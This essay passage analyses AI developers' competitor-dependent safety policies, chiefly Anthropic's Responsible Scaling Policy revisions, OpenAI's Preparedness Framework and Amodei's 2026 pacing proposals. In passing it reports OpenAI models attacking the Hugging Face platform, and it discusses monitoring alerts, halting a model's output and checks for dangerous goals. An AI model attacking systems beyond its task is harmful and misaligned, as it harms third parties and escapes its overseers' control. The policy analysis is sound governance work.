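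California's SB 53 partly addresses the argument that a danger exists anyway. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer needn't count the risk of its model explaining how to make a certain poison if a library book already explains it, but the exception doesn't apply if the only other source is Rival B's model. Lawmakers thus accepted that some precautions are pointless when the information is already public, but didn't let AI developers rely on one another's models to make that argument.

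New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, and Firm A could have argued about the cost of its safeguard, much as barge owners did. The final version dropped that ban and, much like California's law, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. A developer that falls short of its framework isn't excused if a rival has none, but each developer writes its own framework.

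## Developers' policies that depend on what competitors do

California and New York let developers write their own safety frameworks, so a developer can decide in advance how it will respond to a careless rival. Several have done so with a *competitor clause*, a passage in a developer's safety policy that makes a measure depend on what rivals do. Such a clause makes "our rivals left us no choice" a rule that staff can follow, rather than just something a company says after a breach.

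### How Anthropic's clause changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, where AI would help to stop it. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

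This exception has most of the elements of a lesser-evil justification, since the danger is grave and close and loosening the restrictions is supposed to help avert it. A company that was only losing customers to a careless competitor couldn't have used the exception.

The second version, from October 2024, had a wider clause. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer put the world at serious risk by reaching, or being about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

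In 2023, Anthropic would loosen its safeguards to help stop a catastrophe, but by 2024 it might loosen them because doing so would hardly make one more likely. An act that causes serious harm needs the first kind of reason, but the second is enough if the act adds very little to harm that would happen anyway.

Whether an addition to risk is small depends on what we compare it with. By leaving out its safeguard, Firm A adds about 1.75 percentage points, more than a third of the 4.94% total risk. If there were instead ten developers as careless as Rival B, each with an independent 3% risk, leaving out the safeguard would still add about 1.33 points, but that would be only about a twentieth of a total of almost 28%. Outsiders would lose nearly as much protection as before. A developer that judges its addition by its share of the total can therefore allow itself to add more risk as the rest of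 the industry gets worse. The clause makes better sense where the dangers overlap, because a model that only provides information that everyone can already get from a rival's model may add almost no risk.

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

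What Anthropic plans to do itself can differ greatly from what it recommends for every developer. Suppose a model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company would extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and send policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early. But it recommends that every developer make a strong case that even well-funded attackers wouldn't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing it. Making that case would probably require much tighter security.

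### Why Anthropic rewrote it

Some of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite have little to do with competition. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped.

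Anthropic's third reason was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined the future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

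That was more honest than keeping a strict rule in name while weakening its terms. But the earlier commitment was to provide the safeguards or not go ahead, and a company that can't provide them can still choose not to go ahead, just as a drug company that can't make a medicine safe can choose not to sell it.

Anthropic claims in its policy that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

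Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", though it thinks it likely enough to prepare for. That sentence was in the February version and was still there in July. Planning ahead is reasonable, since a board that waits may have to decide in a hurry. But Anthropic's forecast could only justify writing a plan, not leaving out a safeguard before the situation arises.

### When Anthropic promises to wait

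In an appendix to version 3.4, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while it has a significant lead |
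| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong case of that kind | Match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments would require Firm A to wait. Firm A isn't in the lead, because Rival B has a comparable model. Rival B has neither strong safety measures nor a better safeguard for Firm A to copy. The commitments therefore don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is when developers most often cite competition as a reason not to wait.

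Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It also made clear in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), but this does not commit it to pausing.

The promise to wait while in the lead fits Anthropic's reasoning well, because a leader can't say that waiting would let a worse developer take over the industry. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", and Anthropic decides what counts as significant. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, its nearest rival keeps working at the same pace, and any lead under two months is insignificant. Each month of delay shortens the lead by a month, so the promise runs out after four months. It would cover a safeguard that took three months to build but not one that took five.

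Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors apply only when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. The second condition fails if even one relevant competitor is careless. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information, and when the evidence is unclear, the commitments don't apply. British safety law instead requires a firm that wants to leave out a precaution to prove its case.

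The second scenario does give other developers a reason to be careful and to let outsiders see that they are. It works like an offer to put down a weapon if everyone else does. Two developers who each made the offer could both end up safer if each could check on the other.

The first two scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models. Models qualify if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second criterion isn't met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing down. For example, if AI used to improve by 10 points a year and would now improve by only 5 without AI's help, tools that bring it back to 10 don't meet the threshold, because progress is double what it would otherwise be but no faster than before.

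In November, the evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. We can't tell from this whether the models are highly capable in the sense Anthropic's policy uses, because the policy also compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much.

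### When Anthropic relies on its rivals' risks

Anthropic also has rules for *marginal risk analysis*, its term for arguing that its models add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because of this argument, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors', how this affected its decision, and what good it expects to do. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

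If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it only with the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

These rules would make Firm A's plea much easier to check, because the firm would have to publish its own 2% figure, its estimate for Rival B and the reasons for both. But the rules mostly cover who decides and what they disclose. They set no maximum for the added risk and no minimum for the good that must come of it, so a board could follow every step and still approve a release that made outsiders less safe.

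### Other developers' clauses

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

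Firm A might meet the last of these conditions, because its 2% risk is lower than Rival B's 3%. It would fail the condition about overall risk, because releasing early raises the total. If Rival B's model already created exactly the danger that the safeguard prevents, Firm A could meet both. OpenAI's clause therefore suits precautions that no longer reduce risk, such as a filter that hides a recipe everyone can already get.

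In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites its models' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra, then unreleased, as reasons for slowing down. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks and needed stronger safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra*.

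OpenAI's new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and says the company is working on a framework to codify such practices. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI accepted that its new process would slow releases.

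These measures all respond to what OpenAI's own models can do or have done, and each would protect people even if no rival copied it. If the rewritten framework keeps the competitor clause, it should probably exempt these measures.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says that some precautions do society much less good unless other developers take them too. It presents these as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that its own adoption of them may depend on what others do. This reasoning is right for some precautions, since securing your own model protects people much less if thieves can easily steal a rival's equally dangerous one. But it doesn't apply to a fault that makes a company's own model attack strangers' computers.

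Meta's February 2025 framework also depends on competitors, though less explicitly. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that people couldn't bring about with existing tools. If a rival's model already makes an attack possible, Meta's model may not count as uniquely enabling it. This test is sensible when a second model adds no risk, but it works badly when two companies are about to release equally dangerous models. Once both models are available, neither uniquely enables the attack, and each company can cite the other's model to justify its own release.

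### What kind of plea each clause makes

| Clause | What it claims | What it supplies | What the developer still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Override | A grave and imminent danger, and consultation with governments | That loosening its rules would help, and that nothing milder would |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Changed duty | Openness about the risk, and a case for regulation | That its addition is small for the people in danger |
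| Anthropic, 2026 | Changed duty, backed by an override | A comparison with rivals, and approval by the board and trust | That the measure is useless alone, or that waiting would make people less safe |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Changed duty | A limit on overall risk, and more protection than the rival | That the rival's model already creates the same danger |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Changed duty | A reason why some measures need wide adoption | Which measures the reason covers |
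| Meta, 2025 | Changed duty | A test of what people can already do | That another source of the danger really adds nothing |

Under most of these clauses, competition changes the duty itself. That is easiest to defend for precautions that work only if everyone takes them, but the clauses often cover other precautions too. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, for example, include protections against theft, which may be worth less if rivals have none. They also include checks that a model hasn't acquired dangerous goals, which protect people from that model whatever rivals do. To justify leaving out those checks, Anthropic would need to argue that competition overrides its duty.

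These clauses all permit the developer to drop the safeguard, so none of them offers an excuse. To offer one, the developer would have to write that dropping the safeguard would be wrong.

A developer that claims competitive pressure overrides a safety duty should also say what it would owe to anyone it hurt. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. But a developer whose override is justified may have taken reasonable care, in which case its victims would get nothing under that rule. In *Vincent*, the shipowner acted reasonably and still had to pay for the damage to the dock.

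### Whether dropping a commitment breaks a promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced it nine months later, and its new safety roadmap contains goals the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared."

Anthropic can reply that it never promised to keep the policy unchanged. It had revised the policy before, and it published its reasons with the new version. On this reading, it promised only to follow whatever version was in force and to change it openly, and it seems to have kept that promise.

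A developer's right to change its policy can't reasonably cover every change. Suppose a shop guarantees refunds but reserves the right to change the guarantee. It may end refunds for future customers, but it can't end them once people arrive with broken kettles. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy before reaching the higher levels of danger, which would make it like a shop that changes its terms before anyone claims a refund. But on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its latest model hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though ruling this out was increasingly difficult.

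Anthropic also already knew about competition in 2023. Its exception that year for a reckless rogue state shows that it had thought about dangerous rivals and decided to loosen its rules only in an emergency. Hobbes held that a fear someone already had when he made a promise doesn't release him from it later. Anthropic has a better case on the other changes it cites, such as slow governments and inconclusive tests, because it could reasonably have expected both to go better.

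If Anthropic made a promise, it was to people who can't easily release the company from it. Some employees may have taken their jobs because of it, and some legislators may have felt less need for a strict law. They have a fair complaint even if the company followed its own procedure. Anthropic probably owes them roughly what Thomson's manufacturer owes the customer who gets no widgets: a warning, an explanation and something to make up for the loss.

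The published goals partly make up for the loss of the old commitment. Anthropic aimed to find weaknesses in its filters against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met this goal in October 2026, before its January 2027 deadline, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. So a company can take a nonbinding goal seriously. But Anthropic chose this goal and judged for itself whether it had met it, whereas the old commitment was supposed to stop the company when things went badly.

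The safety duty is separate from the promise. If outsiders were entitled to a safeguard on 23 February 2026, Anthropic couldn't end that entitlement by publishing a new document the next day. A promise can add to a duty, for instance by ruling out commercial reasons the developer could otherwise consider, but withdrawing the promise removes only what it added.

A more recent pledge shows how a developer can narrow a promise without withdrawing it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access to check the company's safety work. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would take part. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objected that only two seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Head Topics'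 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Some limits on access are reasonable, since even ordinary employees can't open every file, but most employees can talk to their colleagues without asking permission. thezvi thinks developers are limiting access partly to protect their intellectual property. If so, the pledge has been narrowed for a commercial reason that was already obvious when Altman made it.

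### Whether a firm that pleads competition must seek a common rule

If competition is what stops a developer from being careful, the developer should want a rule that binds its rivals too, because the rule would remove that obstacle. Campaigning against such a rule would be hard to reconcile with saying that it would take more care if its rivals did. A developer that claims competitive pressure overrides its safety duties has a further reason to seek the rule, because it has to try less harmful options before setting those duties aside. Competitors may also need a government's help, since an agreement among themselves to release fewer products could break competition law.

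If Anthropic bases a decision partly on the risks its rivals pose, its policy requires it to report what it has done to encourage regulation. But it could meet that requirement by reporting very little, such as one meeting with a senator. A better test is whether the developer asks for a rule that would hurt its own business, and whether it keeps asking when the rule is about to pass.

### The proposals of 2026

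Amodei proposed a common approach in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. He suggested three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together.
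3. The United States seeks international coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, recommended similar steps. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its own assessments support its commitments under the accord. The United States has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

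This is some evidence that one developer's restraint can influence others, though OpenAI was under pressure from several directions, including a lawsuit California filed the same week alleging that its culture put growth ahead of safety. The accord doesn't solve the problem of the careless rival. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported in September, so a developer that breaks it gains the same advantage as before.

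The second step has made the least progress, and on 30 November Amodei set out what a law might contain. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles. Developers would assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as at release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block it. Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A regulator would stop models from passing certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

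A law like this would bind Anthropic too, and its rivals couldn't gain by ignoring it. By Hobbes's standard, Anthropic's request for the law is good evidence that it wants a common rule. Amodei gives no figures for the capability levels, and it would be better evidence if Anthropic still supported the law after legislators had set them.

In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, The Straits Times reports. That is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. If he is right, the gap is roughly how much protection people lose because the company is acting alone. Anthropic may lengthen the period later, and Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. He would still need to explain why the company can wait 14 days but not 30.

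Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay. So the company has chosen more restraint than its policy requires, though Diario TI notes that he presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

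Keeping them experimental lets Anthropic stop if they turn out badly, but it also gives up some of their value. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to caution, so a rival has less reason to respond to a pause that could end at any time.

### Objections to the proposals

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A rule that slowed everyone equally could help keep Anthropic ahead. This advantage doesn't make the rule a bad one, but it is a good reason for someone else to set it. Amodei's November proposals partly meet the objection by giving the decision to public agencies.

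Others think the proposals are too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

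Only the worry about authoritarian states depends on what rivals do. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The question is useful for any developer that cites competition as a reason to continue. If the developer would refuse even a pause that everyone joined, its rivals aren't the main reason it continues, and it should defend its other reasons directly.

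Amodei also weakens the common argument that a company must stay ahead to influence others. He hopes to start a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company push others to copy them. For example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can influence others to some extent without leading. A developer that says it must drop a safeguard to keep its influence should therefore show how much influence it would lose by coming second.

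He adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". He does not make this conditional on what competitors do, though his company's policy includes the argument that stopping alone could make the world less safe. The statement and the policy may be compatible if he means a danger so great that no developer could manage it, because having a careful company in the lead would then offer no protection. But Anthropic would have to reach that conclusion itself, while its revenue and its position among developers depended on continuing.
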